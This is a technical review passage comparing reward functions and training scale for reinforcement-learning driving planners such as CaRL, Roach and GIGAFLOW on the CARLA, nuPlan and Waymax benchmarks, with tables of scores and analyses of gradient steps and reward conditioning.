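In nuPlan, this reward caused problems because a scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that has finished has no more progress to make. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained this way drove aggressively, pushing for quick progress and doing less to avoid collisions. They give no figures for this behaviour, but it fits the estimate of how much reward a car loses by crashing. The car never has more than 15 seconds of reward left to lose, and after finishing the route it can lose only T.

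They solved the problem by mixing the ordinary reward with a constant payment for each step that the car survives:

r*ₜ = (1 − s) × rₜ + s × 100 / N

N is the number of steps in a scene (150), and s is the share of the total that comes from surviving. With s set to 0.6, progress along the route is worth up to 40 points and survival up to 60, so the maximum is still 100.

Suppose a car finishes its route perfectly after 10 seconds and then immediately hits something. Under the ordinary reward it gets 99 points instead of 100, again ignoring discounting. With the bonus it gets 40 points for progress and 40 for surviving two thirds of the scene, minus 0.4 for the scaled deduction, for a total of 79.6. The crash therefore lowers the reward by about 20 points with the bonus, compared with 1 point without it.

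The bonus also rewards a car for standing still. A car that never moves collects 60 points, more than the 49.6 it would get for driving half the route in half the time and then crashing, so the reward in nuPlan passes the test that the CARLA version fails. Rewarding a car for doing nothing can discourage driving in composite rewards. This is less likely in nuPlan because scenes start with the car moving at the recorded human driver's speed. The policy therefore makes progress from its first steps and can learn that driving on earns up to 40 points more than stopping.

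The reward for nuPlan keeps the formula's shape but changes many of its conditions, though Jaeger and colleagues describe the changes as minimal. Of the six hard penalties, only those for collisions and leaving the road remain. A collision does not count while the car is stationary, because replayed traffic can drive into it. They dropped the penalties for red lights and stop signs partly because errors in the recorded data make even the human drivers appear to ignore them. The lane penalty now starts half a metre from the centre line, since parked cars can make it sensible to drive off centre. The comfort limits are much tighter, with braking limited to about 4 metres per second squared instead of 20. The comfort and time-to-collision penalties last until the end of the scene.

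### How simple is the reward?

The CaRL reward is no simpler than the one it replaced in terms of how much detail a designer has to specify. The CARLA version has eleven conditions besides route completion, six hard penalties and five soft ones, while Roach's reward has five terms. Comfort alone needs six pairs of limits, and time to collision depends on a small hand-written traffic forecast.

The reward also includes a rule about how to drive, a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues classify staying near the middle as shaping, and the benchmark does not require it. Jaeger and colleagues included the penalty because without it the policy still learned to drive but ignored lanes and treated the whole drivable area as one surface, which looked unnatural. Their second principle therefore holds in the narrower sense that no planner sets a target speed or position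 for the car, but not as a claim that the reward specifies only outcomes.

The CARLA reward does not add competing terms together. Keeping to the lane centre, for example, earns nothing by itself and only preserves the reward for progress, so a stationary car gets zero however well it is positioned.

The designer still has to decide how much a near miss or a sharp turn should reduce the reward for progress. But a car that stands still can't earn more than zero, however well it scores on driving style. This guarantee no longer holds when the reward adds terms together, as it does with the survival bonus and in a version tuned to nuPlan's score, which adds up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort.

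*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) also combines multiplication with separate deductions. It scores 3.2-second stretches of driving in nuPlan data. Its reward multiplies progress by six factors for qualities such as speed, lane position and comfort. Each factor is at least 0.1, so poor driving reduces the reward for progress without cancelling it. The reward then subtracts penalties for close calls with other road users or the edge of the road. A collision or a serious departure from the road replaces the return for the whole stretch with −5.

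Selim and colleagues train on a fixed set of recorded drives, without trial and error in a simulator. Their policy starts by imitating human driving, so it does not have to learn that moving is worthwhile. They can probably use a larger crash penalty than CaRL can, because a CaRL policy starts with random actions and must keep some reward despite its early crashes.

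## What happened when each reward was trained at larger scale?

With small mini-batches, Roach's five-term reward produced better driving than the route-completion reward. When Jaeger and colleagues made the mini-batches four times larger, the order reversed. The policy trained on Roach's reward hardly drove at all, while the one trained on route completion improved. They then trained with the route-completion reward on 30 times as much data, but did not train with Roach's reward at that scale.

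### The test routes and the training runs

The CARLA scores come from longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long, in six small towns. On each route the car meets 5 to 21 staged hazards of seven types, and the background traffic drives at up to 80 km/h. For most results, Jaeger and colleagues trained five policies from different random seeds and evaluated each one three times, so each of these scores averages 540 drives. The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation across seeds.

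None of these runs uses self-play. The training towns include all six test towns, so the scores do not measure driving on unfamiliar maps. CARLA comes with few ready-made hazards, and training on the same ones millions of times would probably lead to overfitting. The team therefore wrote a script that generates random 1 km routes and tries to place a hazard about every 100 metres.

Zhang and colleagues had trained the original Roach without staged hazards, so Jaeger and colleagues rewrote the training code and retrained Roach. The main obstacle was that CARLA can take up to a minute to set up a new route. They kept each simulator in one town and computed the routes in advance, which let them train Roach on 10 million samples in 32 hours on one GPU.

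### Better PPO settings for the same reward

Roach scored 22 ± 14 with its original PPO settings. With these settings, PPO collects 12,288 samples, splits them into 48 mini-batches and goes through them 20 times, so it takes 960 gradient steps before it discards the data. By the last step, the policy may differ a lot from the one that collected the samples. Roach can still train this way because its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is very low.

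Jaeger and colleagues replaced these settings with ones other researchers had developed for Atari video games. With the new settings, training collects only 1,024 samples at a time, takes 16 gradient steps on them, and uses a learning rate 25 times higher. Roach's score rose to 33 ± 10, and training took 22 hours instead of 32. The PPO-trained policy outputs a probability distribution over steering and acceleration, and using the distribution's mean instead of its most likely value raised the score to 34 ± 7.

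These 12 points came without any change to the reward. When two planners use different PPO settings, the gap between their scores is therefore weak evidence about their rewards, unless it is much larger than 12 points. The settings also depend on each other. When the team raised only the learning rate to the Atari value and kept Roach's other settings, the score fell to 2 ± 1.

The switch also removed Roach's exploration loss, which provided extra guidance on when to brake or accelerate. Training with Roach's reward evidently worked without this loss at a mini-batch size of 256, but it may have required the loss at larger sizes.

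### Quadrupling the mini-batch

The main experiment trained both rewards with the Atari settings at two mini-batch sizes. The scores are Driving Scores:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (five summed terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At 256, the route-completion reward, which gives the policy fewer hints, scored 13 points lower. This agrees with the earlier work that found simple rewards insufficient in traffic. At 1,024, the route-completion reward gained 17 points, and results varied much less across seeds.

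The policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck at 1,024. On many routes it did not drive, which gave it good position and heading terms but a poor speed term. By the end of training it had started to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

The drop from 34 to 2 is far too large to be chance variation across five seeds, but the difference between the two rewards at their best could be. Route completion leads by 38 to 34, and with five seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points. At this scale, a designer who could choose the mini-batch size freely would have little reason to prefer either reward. The case for the route-completion reward therefore depends on what larger mini-batches make possible.

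The experiment also replaced one complete reward with another, and the two differ in how they combine their terms, whether rules set a desired speed, and how far the car may stray from its route. Jaeger and colleagues did not test versions in between, such as Roach's reward without its position and heading terms, or with its terms multiplied. Their result shows that one popular composite reward failed at a larger mini-batch size, but not which property made it fail.

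### How many gradient steps did each policy get?

Larger mini-batches have a side effect that the experiment did not control for. If the amount of driving data stays the same, PPO takes fewer gradient steps:

gradient steps = samples × epochs / mini-batch size

| Run | Samples | Epochs | Mini-batch | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach, original settings | 10 million | 20 | 256 | 781,000 |
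| Both rewards, smaller mini-batch | 10 million | 4 | 256 | 156,000 |
| Both rewards, larger mini-batch | 10 million | 4 | 1,024 | 39,000 |
| Route completion, final CARLA run | 300 million | 3 | 16,384 | 55,000 |

Jaeger and colleagues do not give the number of samples next to the scores for the larger mini-batch, but their other figures suggest it was 10 million. They report that training at this stage of the project ran at 130 samples per second for 22 hours, which comes to 10.3 million samples. They obtained the larger mini-batches by collecting four times as much driving before each update, which left 16 gradient steps per update. Ten million samples then allow about 2,400 updates instead of 9,800.

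The policy that failed on Roach's reward had a quarter as many gradient steps as the one that scored 34. It was also still improving when training ended, since it had just begun to accelerate, and with more steps it might have learned to steer as well. Training on Roach's reward with a mini-batch of 1,024 and 40 million samples would test this, because it restores the 156,000 steps. At 130 samples per second, each seed would take about three and a half days. The team reports no such run.

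However, the route-completion reward had the same cut in gradient steps and still gained 17 points, and the final CARLA run reached a much higher score with only 55,000 steps. A policy can therefore learn to drive in CARLA within roughly this many steps. But this has been shown only for the route-completion reward, and Roach's reward may need more steps.

The experiment is a fair test for someone with a fixed 10 million samples, and larger mini-batches are clearly a bad idea with Roach's reward in that setting. However, a team that scales up training increases the mini-batch size because it has more samples, so the number of steps need not fall. The conclusion that Roach's reward would fail there too is an extrapolation.

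The missing exploration loss is a second uncontrolled difference. The loss was meant partly to get stuck cars moving, which the failed policy needed. Jaeger and colleagues did not try adding it back at the larger mini-batch size.

### From 10 million to 300 million samples

Before the large run, the team made several changes to the policy trained on route completion. Reducing the number of epochs from four to three raised its score from 38 to 40, and adding normalization layers to the network raised it to 42. Giving the critic extra information and restricting the action distribution made almost no difference.

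The last change, to the input image, lowered the score from 41 to 31. Roach's image shows 30 metres ahead of the car and 8 metres behind it. A vehicle approaching from behind at 80 km/h crosses those 8 metres in less than half a second, so collisions often could not be predicted from the image. The new image covers 78 metres ahead and 50 behind, and shows the planned route only inside intersections. Vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but the car took more wrong turns and route completion dropped from 94 to 63 percent. Jaeger and colleagues kept the new image because they found that scores above 50 required a wider view.

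They then trained on 300 million samples with a mini-batch size of 16,384:

| Samples | Mini-batch | Driving Score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,024 | 31 ± 7 | 63 ± 8 |
| 300 million | 16,384 | 64 ± 2 | 82 ± 1 |

The result is an average over three seeds instead of five. Training took a week on an eight-GPU server, and frequent CARLA simulator crashes roughly doubled the time.

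The 33-point improvement is large and shows that the route-completion reward keeps working at a mini-batch size 64 times that of the original Roach. It somewhat overstates the effect of scale, though, because the new input had just lowered the starting score by 10 points. The gain is 22 points over the best policy at 10 million samples, which used the narrower view and scored 42.

The number of samples, the mini-batch size and the number of parallel simulators all rose at once, and the number of gradient steps almost doubled, from 29,000 to 55,000. We therefore cannot tell from this run how much of the benefit came from more data and how much from larger mini-batches. In practice, training on more data calls for larger mini-batches, because with a mini-batch size of 1,024, three passes through 300 million samples would take 879,000 sequential gradient steps.

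The team did not train any composite reward on 300 million samples in CARLA. Roach's is the only composite reward for which they report CARLA scores at more than one mini-batch size. A single run with Roach's reward at the final scale would have tested their main claim directly and taken another week on the same server.

### CaRL and other planners

On longest6 v2, Jaeger and colleagues compared the final policy, CaRL, with four planners.

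| Planner | Method | Driving Score | Route completion | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive (reproduced) | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39 | 2.55 |

PDM-Lite has access to the type and parameters of each upcoming hazard, an advantage no real car would have. It also has special rules for some hazards. It drives more slowly than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with 16.4.

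The simple reward accounts for only part of CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach. Roach's score of 22 in the table comes from its original PPO settings, and better settings alone had raised it to 34. Changing the reward and the mini-batch size together added 4 points. Most of the remaining gain came with 30 times more data and a wider view. The reward's share of that gain is unknown because nobody has tested whether Roach's reward would have failed at the same scale.

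Think2Drive's score is even weaker evidence about rewards, because the system learns mostly inside a world model instead of with PPO, and the reproduction trained on only about 1.9 million simulator steps. The Think2Drive paper reported a Driving Score of 56.8 on what it called the official test routes. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that these were CARLA's unmodified long routes, where a car faces about 90 hazards in a row. They estimate that Think2Drive's reported success rate of 84 percent per hazard would give a score of about 0.6 on those routes. Neither score shows how Think2Drive's reward would perform with PPO and more data.

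### A summed reward that worked on nuPlan

The same project provides the best counterexample to a general rule against composite rewards. On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues first trained CaRL on 500 million samples with route completion, multiplied penalties and a survival bonus. They then trained a second version for nuPlan's own score. This version adds terms for progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort in the score's ratio of 5:5:4:2, instead of multiplying progress by penalties for the other three. They also doubled the samples to 1 billion and the mini-batch size from 4,096 to 8,192.

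| Planner | CLS, replayed traffic | CLS, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL, multiplied penalties, 500 million samples | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, added terms, 1 billion samples | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |

The version with added terms was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. In replayed traffic, its comfort score rose from 89.1 to 97.1. Comfort has 2/16 of the weight in the weighted average, so this increase accounts for about 1 point of the 2.6-point gain. Better route completion and time to collision together account for about 1 more point. At-fault collisions hardly changed.

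The large rise in comfort suggests that the new reward helped, not just the extra data. Under the multiplied reward, a car that exceeds all six comfort limits keeps half of its reward for progress, whereas the summed reward gives comfort the same weight as the test does. But the team did not train with the multiplied reward on 1 billion samples or with the summed reward on 500 million, so the size of each effect is unknown.

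PPO can work with large mini-batches even when the reward adds terms together. The nuPlan reward succeeded at a mini-batch size eight times that at which Roach's reward failed in CARLA. It was also trained for far more gradient steps than Roach's reward, so Roach's reward may have failed partly because it had too few. The nuPlan run took about 488,000 steps, the same as the first nuPlan version, because the number of samples and the mini-batch size both doubled.

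In preliminary CARLA experiments, Jaeger and colleagues found that the summed reward made driving worse, though they give no figures. Their reason is that a car can get the full score for speed, comfort and time to collision without moving. Those three qualities make up 11 of the 16 parts in the 5:5:4:2 ratio, or 69 percent. On nuPlan, the car is already moving when a scene starts, and if it stops, replayed traffic may run into it. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the summed reward only for maximizing the nuPlan score.

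The composite reward gave the best result in nuPlan but a poor one in the other simulator. It was closely aligned with nuPlan's scoring metric, and nuPlan starts the car in motion, which kept the policy from learning to stand still. A composite reward may therefore scale well when the test weighs the same qualities against each other and the car is already moving at the start.

### Later results in CARLA

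Later projects have retested CaRL or reused its reward, but none of those described here trained both a simple and a composite reward at several scales.

Two papers compare CaRL with other planners. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) gives Driving Scores on the Longest6 routes of 67.9 for CaRL, 64.0 for PDM-Lite and 70.6 for PlanT 2.0, a newer imitation planner. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) gives its own planner 74.7 on longest6 v2 and CaRL 64. CaRL still scores reasonably well, but it no longer has the highest score among learned planners. Neither evaluation shows how the rewards behave in training.

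*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept Roach's five-term reward, PPO settings and limit of 10 million samples, but changed the policy's outputs from steering and throttle to an acceleration and a sideways position. A planner turns these into a smooth path for the next second. On 76 routes from the older Leaderboard 1.0, this raised the Driving Score from Roach's 75 to 80. The released CaRL policy scored 58 on these routes and often got stuck.

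Lim and colleagues warn that the comparison with CaRL is not fully fair, because CaRL was trained with a different car model and a different version of CARLA. These differences make it a poor test of the reward. The improvement over Roach is more informative, because it shows that a composite reward can still support better driving at a small scale when another part of the system improves.

*Driving Beyond Privilege* compares a dense reward with a sparse one, but only in single-GPU training runs with three seeds per setting.

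*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) provides the most useful new evidence on scale. It used CaRL's reward to improve a vision-language-action model, which plans the car's path from camera images and text instructions. Such a model is too large to train by trial and error from the start, so the team first trained it to imitate about 3.1 million recorded driving samples. They then froze its vision and language parts and used PPO to learn small corrections to its planned path and speed.

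Imitation alone gave a Driving Score of 18.4 on longest6 v2, and the model failed to complete any route successfully. After PPO training on 100 million samples, it scored 39.9 and succeeded on 25 percent of the routes. Shi and colleagues also trained at two smaller scales:

| Samples | Mini-batch | Gradient steps per epoch | Driving Score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 256 | 39,000 | 12.7 | 0% |
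| 40 million | 1,024 | 39,000 | 25.3 | 13.9% |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 24,000 | 39.9 | 25.0% |

After the smallest run, the model performed worse than it had after imitation alone. The middle run used four times as many samples and mini-batches four times as large, so the two runs took the same number of gradient steps if they used the same number of epochs. The middle run's score was still twice as high. The CARLA comparison of rewards lacks this control for the number of gradient steps, although the extra data and the larger mini-batches could each have contributed to the gain here. The largest run improved further with fewer gradient steps per epoch.

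Performance with CaRL's reward therefore kept improving with scale in a second system, which drives from camera images and is first trained by imitation. Shi and colleagues did not train the model with any other reward, so their results cannot show whether performance would have improved as much with a composite reward.

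## How did GIGAFLOW scale with nine summed terms?

Apple's GIGAFLOW, the largest training run in this research, used a composite reward of nine summed terms. Its mini-batches held 256,000 samples, 250 times the size at which Roach's reward failed in CARLA, yet its policy beat the best earlier planners the team compared it with on nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax. Summing many terms therefore does not by itself stop PPO from scaling. However, goals and infractions account for most of GIGAFLOW's reward because the terms differ so much in size, and the team did not have to choose one set of weights before training.

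### A trillion steps of driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues started from eight maps with 136 km of road and stretched, sheared and flipped them into 128 variants. Each simulated world holds 1 to 150 agents. Each agent starts in a random place and has to reach a final goal, sometimes passing through up to three waypoints first. The team scripted no scenarios and used no recordings of human driving, so skills such as merging and turning across oncoming traffic had to develop from agents getting in each other's way.

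One policy network controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the agent's speed and lane position, the nearby road layout, the distance to the goal, and the positions and speeds of up to 20 neighbours. It picks one of twelve actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. The policy and the critic have only about 3 million parameters each, which helps the system make 7.4 million driving decisions per second while it collects data.

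On eight GPUs, GIGAFLOW simulated and learned from about 1.2 million agent steps per second. The full run reached a trillion agent steps in just under ten days. That amounts to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving, at an average of about 19 km/h. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

Most of this driving was uneventful. On a straight, empty road the critic already predicts the return well, so the advantage is close to zero and the sample hardly changes the network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard such samples before computing gradients, a technique they call advantage filtering. After each round of driving, they update a moving average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch, then drop every sample whose absolute advantage is below 1 percent of that average. The filter removed about 80 percent of samples and raised training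 speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second.

If a fifth of the trillion samples remain, and PPO goes through them three times in mini-batches of 256,000, training takes about 2.3 million gradient steps. GIGAFLOW therefore used very large mini-batches and still took about 60 times as many gradient steps as the CARLA run in which Roach's reward failed. Its success leaves open the possibility that Roach's reward failed partly because training was too short.

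### The nine terms

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues split the lane term into two formulas, so the table has ten rows. α is the weight of the term, v is the speed in metres per second, θ is the angle between the car and its lane, and Δt is the step length, 0.3 seconds.

| Term | When it applies | Reward | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car comes close enough to a waypoint or its final goal | +1 | None |
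| Collision | The car hits a vehicle or pedestrian | −(α + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | The car leaves the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Stop line | The car crosses a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | The car exceeds a limit on acceleration or jerk | −α for each limit | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | At every step | αΔt × [min(cos θ, 0) + β × min(v cos θ, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − 2θ/π)] | 0.00025 to 0.025, with β from 0 to 1 |
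| Lane position | At every step | A small reward at the preferred position, which becomes a penalty further away | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Velocity | The car moves along its lane at more than 2.5 m/s | +αΔt × cos θ | 0.0025 |
| Reverse | The car drives backwards | −αΔt | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Timestep | The car is moving or accelerating | −αΔt | 0.000025 |

For the goal term, the car must come within a radius that varies from 2 to 12 metres between agents. At the final goal it must also have slowed to below 3 metres per second, but it can pass waypoints at any speed. The preferred lane position varies too, by up to half a metre to either side of the centre.

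The comfort term sets limits of 3 m/s² for forward acceleration or braking, 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, and 5 m/s³ for jerk. The four forward options change acceleration at rates of −15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³, so the jerk limit mainly discourages emergency braking.

The first two parts of the lane-direction formula are zero unless the car faces against the traffic, in which case they become a penalty, and β sets how fast that penalty grows with speed. The last part gives a tiny reward for driving parallel to the lane.

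The velocity term is a shaping reward in the sense used for earlier planners. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that it speeds up early training and produces policies that better avoid gridlock. But the reward for moving does not increase above 2.5 metres per second, so the term does not set a target speed. Unlike Roach's speed term, none of GIGAFLOW's terms compares the car with the output of a rule-based planner.

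### Events count for more than style

The terms fall into two size ranges. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and colliding, leaving the road or running a red light can lose anywhere from a fraction of a point to several points. The lane, velocity, reverse and timestep terms are mostly worth thousandths of a point per second. The velocity term, for example, earns at most 0.0025 points per second. An episode lasts up to six minutes, so the term can add at most 0.9 points, less than the reward for reaching one goal.

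Suppose an agent has the weights that the team later used to test for safe driving, including 3 for collisions and 0.05 for comfort. It drives in the middle of its lane for a minute at 10 metres per second and stops at its goal. Ignoring discounting and any comfort penalties, it earns 1 point for the goal, 0.15 for velocity and about 0.02 for its lane position and direction, and loses 0.0015 to the timestep penalty, for a total of about 1.17. If the agent crashes at that speed instead, the collision term alone subtracts 4 points.

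In Roach's reward, nine steps of ordinary driving offset the penalty for a crash at 5 metres per second. A GIGAFLOW agent would need 200 to 1,400 seconds of velocity reward to offset a crash at the same speed, depending on its collision weight. Standing still earns almost nothing under GIGAFLOW's reward, unlike under Roach's.

Comfort is the only style term that can match the event terms in size. Its formula does not multiply by Δt, so the penalty applies in full at every step. With a weight of 0.05, exceeding one limit for three steps (0.9 seconds) subtracts 0.15 points, which cancels the velocity reward from a minute of driving.

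At the other extreme, the timestep penalty is so small that it can hardly matter. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare it to the discount factor, except that it doesn't apply to a stationary car, which should make agents more patient at junctions. But the penalty for ten seconds of driving is only 0.00025 points. Over the same ten seconds, discounting reduces the value of a future goal by about 3 percent, or 0.03 points. That is more than 100 times as much, and discounting continues while the car waits.

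GIGAFLOW's reward is composite, but goals and infractions dominate the sum, much as they would in a simple reward. "Minimalistic" fairly describes that balance, but not the number of formulas and weights. GIGAFLOW is therefore good evidence against avoiding summed rewards in general, but much weaker evidence that a reward with style terms as large as Roach's would scale.

### Reward conditioning, step by step

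GIGAFLOW leaves most of the reward weights to be chosen after training. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a separate set of weights for every agent, uniformly from the ranges in the table. It adds them to that agent's observations and uses them to compute the agent's reward throughout the episode. PPO updates the shared network on pooled samples from all agents. Because the same action can be good under one set of weights and bad under another, the network learns to adapt its behaviour to the weights it receives.

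The critic also needs the weights. Without them, it could predict only an average return across agents with different priorities. A crash would then look worse than expected for a cautious agent and better than expected for a reckless one, partly because of their weights, which their actions can't change.

If two agents approach the same junction at 8 metres per second, one with a collision weight of 0.3 would lose 1.1 points in a crash, while one with a weight of 2.8 would lose 3.6. The same network controls both, but the first agent has reason to push ahead and the second has reason to yield. Neither agent observes the other's weights or goal, so the cautious one has to judge from the other car's movements whether that car will give way.

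By a rough calculation, waiting one second reduces the value of a goal by about 0.0033 points. If each agent has one goal left and the other reward terms don't matter, the reckless agent gains from going first when the risk of a crash is below about 0.3 percent, and the cautious one when it is below about 0.1 percent. The corresponding estimate for CaRL in CARLA, without its time-to-collision penalty, was 8.5 percent. GIGAFLOW's thresholds are lower because its discount factor makes a delay reduce the value of a goal much less, and because its collision penalty is large compared with the reward for a goal.

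Discounting still gives agents some reason to run red lights, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds. An agent with one remaining goal loses about 0.03 points by waiting that long, so it gains from running the light only if its stop-line weight is close to zero. They report that the policy still waits at the much longer red lights that sometimes occur in the benchmarks. Here they changed the simulator to make the reward work, whereas CaRL relies on a fixed deduction for running the light.

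The lane-direction weight has an even wider range of effects. Driving against the traffic for ten seconds at 10 metres per second lowered one agent's reward by 0.0025 points and another's by 2.75. Most agents therefore keep to their side of the road, but a few will drive the wrong way, and the others have to deal with them.

The team added two kinds of erratic driver that reward weights alone would not produce. Up to 5 percent of agents sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at random moments. The policy learns from sharing the road with these agents, but not from their driving.

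After training, a user can set the reward weights by hand without changing the network. For their safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision, off-road and stop-line weights to the top of their ranges. Lowering the stop-line weight makes the same policy more likely to run a red light.

To find out which settings affect driving most, the researchers tried 200 random combinations in nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred lane position explained the most variation, followed by the goal radius, the lane-position weight, the comfort weight and the two lane-direction weights. The collision weight was not among these six. Small style terms can evidently still determine which path a car takes, probably because most scenes have several crash-free paths to the goal. The goal and collision terms barely distinguish between these paths.

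### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on all the benchmarks without training it on any of them:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, reactive traffic (closed-loop score) | 93.8 | 92.2, Diffusion-ES |
| CARLA Longest6 (Driving Score) | 92 | 83, a rule-based expert |
| CARLA LAV routes (Driving Score) | 99 | 92, the same expert |
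| Waymax (the team's own score) | 99.16 | At most 94.3, an imitation policy |

The CARLA score of 92 is not comparable with CaRL's 64, which comes from the harder longest6 v2.

The team calculated a single Waymax score by multiplying a score for distance driven by the share of scenes without a collision or a departure from the road. The policy collided in 0.43 percent of scenes and left the road in another 0.43 percent. The recorded human drives score at most 99.07 by the same calculation. This score does not measure how humanlike the driving is, and the policy's path differed from the human driver's by 5.87 metres on average, compared with 2.26 for the imitation policy.

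So few failures were left that the team could review the collisions individually, and they blame the benchmark for nearly all of them. Of 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, they attribute nine to sensor noise or invalid starting positions, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, they count only five of 187 collisions as the policy's fault. These are the team's own judgements, but they published videos of the cases. At this level, gaining another percentage point is weak evidence of a better reward.

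Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the policy drives about 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. They measured this in GIGAFLOW's own simulator with 50 agents per world, all controlled by the same policy with cautious weights. For this test, they removed the random disturbances used in training, raised the decision rate from about 3 to 15 per second and made each agent perceive vehicles as 10 cm larger on every side.

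Human drivers in the United States travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to the paper. Comparing this with GIGAFLOW's rate is unfair because human drivers have to see the road and share it with strangers, whereas GIGAFLOW's agents receive accurate positions and meet copies of themselves. Still, GIGAFLOW's result shows that a shared policy trained on a sum of nine reward terms can keep dense simulated traffic moving with almost no accidents.

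The team names sensing as one of the main gaps between its work and a real car, and suggests combining self-play with simulated camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) apply self-play to end-to-end models, which learn to drive directly from sensor data. They point out that these models usually learn from human recordings, which cover a limited range of situations and often give a model no feedback on its own driving.

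### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained each policy in their ablations for 660 GPU-hours, about a third of the 1,900 used for the final run.

Advantage filtering improved the policy as well as speeding up training. Without it, performance on the CARLA LAV routes levelled off substantially lower, and agents in self-play failed to reach up to 5 percent of their goals in time. The team had expected only faster training. The team suggests that the filter helps because it concentrates training on rare events, which ordinary driving would otherwise swamp.

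GIGAFLOW's sample filter affects any comparison with Roach's reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained on every sample they collected, so the rare moments that decide whether a car learns to brake or steer made up a small part of each mini-batch. GIGAFLOW's mini-batches contain only the most informative fifth of a much larger pool. Roach's reward might work better with large mini-batches if it were trained with such a filter, but nobody has tried this.

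The second set of ablations covers the randomization. One variant has no reward conditioning, another has no randomization of the reward, and three more remove random disturbances to the car's motion, variation in how vehicles respond to the controls, or both. For each variant, the team added up how many points it fell short of a perfect score on nuPlan, Waymax and the CARLA LAV routes. The final policy falls about 8 points short in total, more than 6 of them on nuPlan. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show the variants' results only in a bar chart, without stating the values or discussing them.

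Randomizing the reward weights is separate from conditioning the agent on them. If an agent had random weights that it did not observe, traffic would still vary, but the agent would have to guess its own priorities. With fixed weights, every agent has the same priorities, so there is nothing to condition on.

None of these ablations removes a reward term. The team did not compare the nine-term sum with a reward for goals and collisions alone, or with one that multiplies progress by penalties as CaRL does. The only evidence about an individual term is their remark that the velocity term helps early in training. GIGAFLOW therefore shows that its reward was sufficient for good driving at this scale, but a simpler reward might have done as well.

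The GIGAFLOW team also used an automated search on a simplified version of the simulator to choose some of the PPO and simulator settings, including the learning-rate schedule and the unusually long 0.3-second time step. Roach's reward, by contrast, failed with settings borrowed from work on Atari games.

### Does learning many driving styles waste samples?

Jaeger and colleagues question whether reward conditioning is efficient. A reward-conditioned policy has to learn many ways of driving at once, including reckless ones that no benchmark requires, and this may use up samples that could have improved a single good driver. Their own nuPlan policy, CaRL, scored 93.1 in reactive traffic after 1 billion samples, while GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 after a trillion.

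The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a sample. In GIGAFLOW, each agent's step counts as one, and a world has about 75 agents on average, with the number spread evenly between 1 and 150. CaRL has only one learning car per scene. Steps also differ in length, lasting 0.3 seconds in GIGAFLOW and 0.1 seconds in CaRL's nuPlan training.

| Measure | GIGAFLOW | CaRL on nuPlan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
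| Steps by learning agents | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Steps left after filtering | About 200 billion | 1 billion | 200 |
| Steps of a whole scene | About 13 billion | 1 billion | 13 |
| Time driven by learning agents | 9,500 years | 3.2 years | 3,000 |

Jaeger and colleagues suspect that cars in the same scene give nearly identical experience. If so, counting scenes is the fairer comparison, and GIGAFLOW used only about 13 times as much data. If every car's experience is equally useful, the ratio is 1,000 or more. The effective ratio is probably somewhere in between, because cars in the same queue have similar experiences but cars at opposite ends of a town have little in common.

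The policies also trained for different tasks. CaRL trained in nuPlan, and the version that scored 93.1 had a reward tuned to nuPlan's score. GIGAFLOW trained on altered CARLA maps, without nuPlan's roads, traffic or scoring. The same network also did well in CARLA and Waymax. Some of GIGAFLOW's extra samples presumably went toward this wider ability, which the nuPlan score alone does not measure.

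GIGAFLOW also uses much less compute per sample. Its trillion steps took 1,900 GPU-hours, while CaRL's 300 million samples in CARLA took a week on eight GPUs, or about 1,340 GPU-hours. GIGAFLOW collected and learned from more than 2,000 times as many samples per GPU-hour, although the hardware may have differed. With a fast simulator, wasted samples may use very little compute. The criticism matters more for slow simulators such as CARLA, or for systems that must generate camera images at every step.

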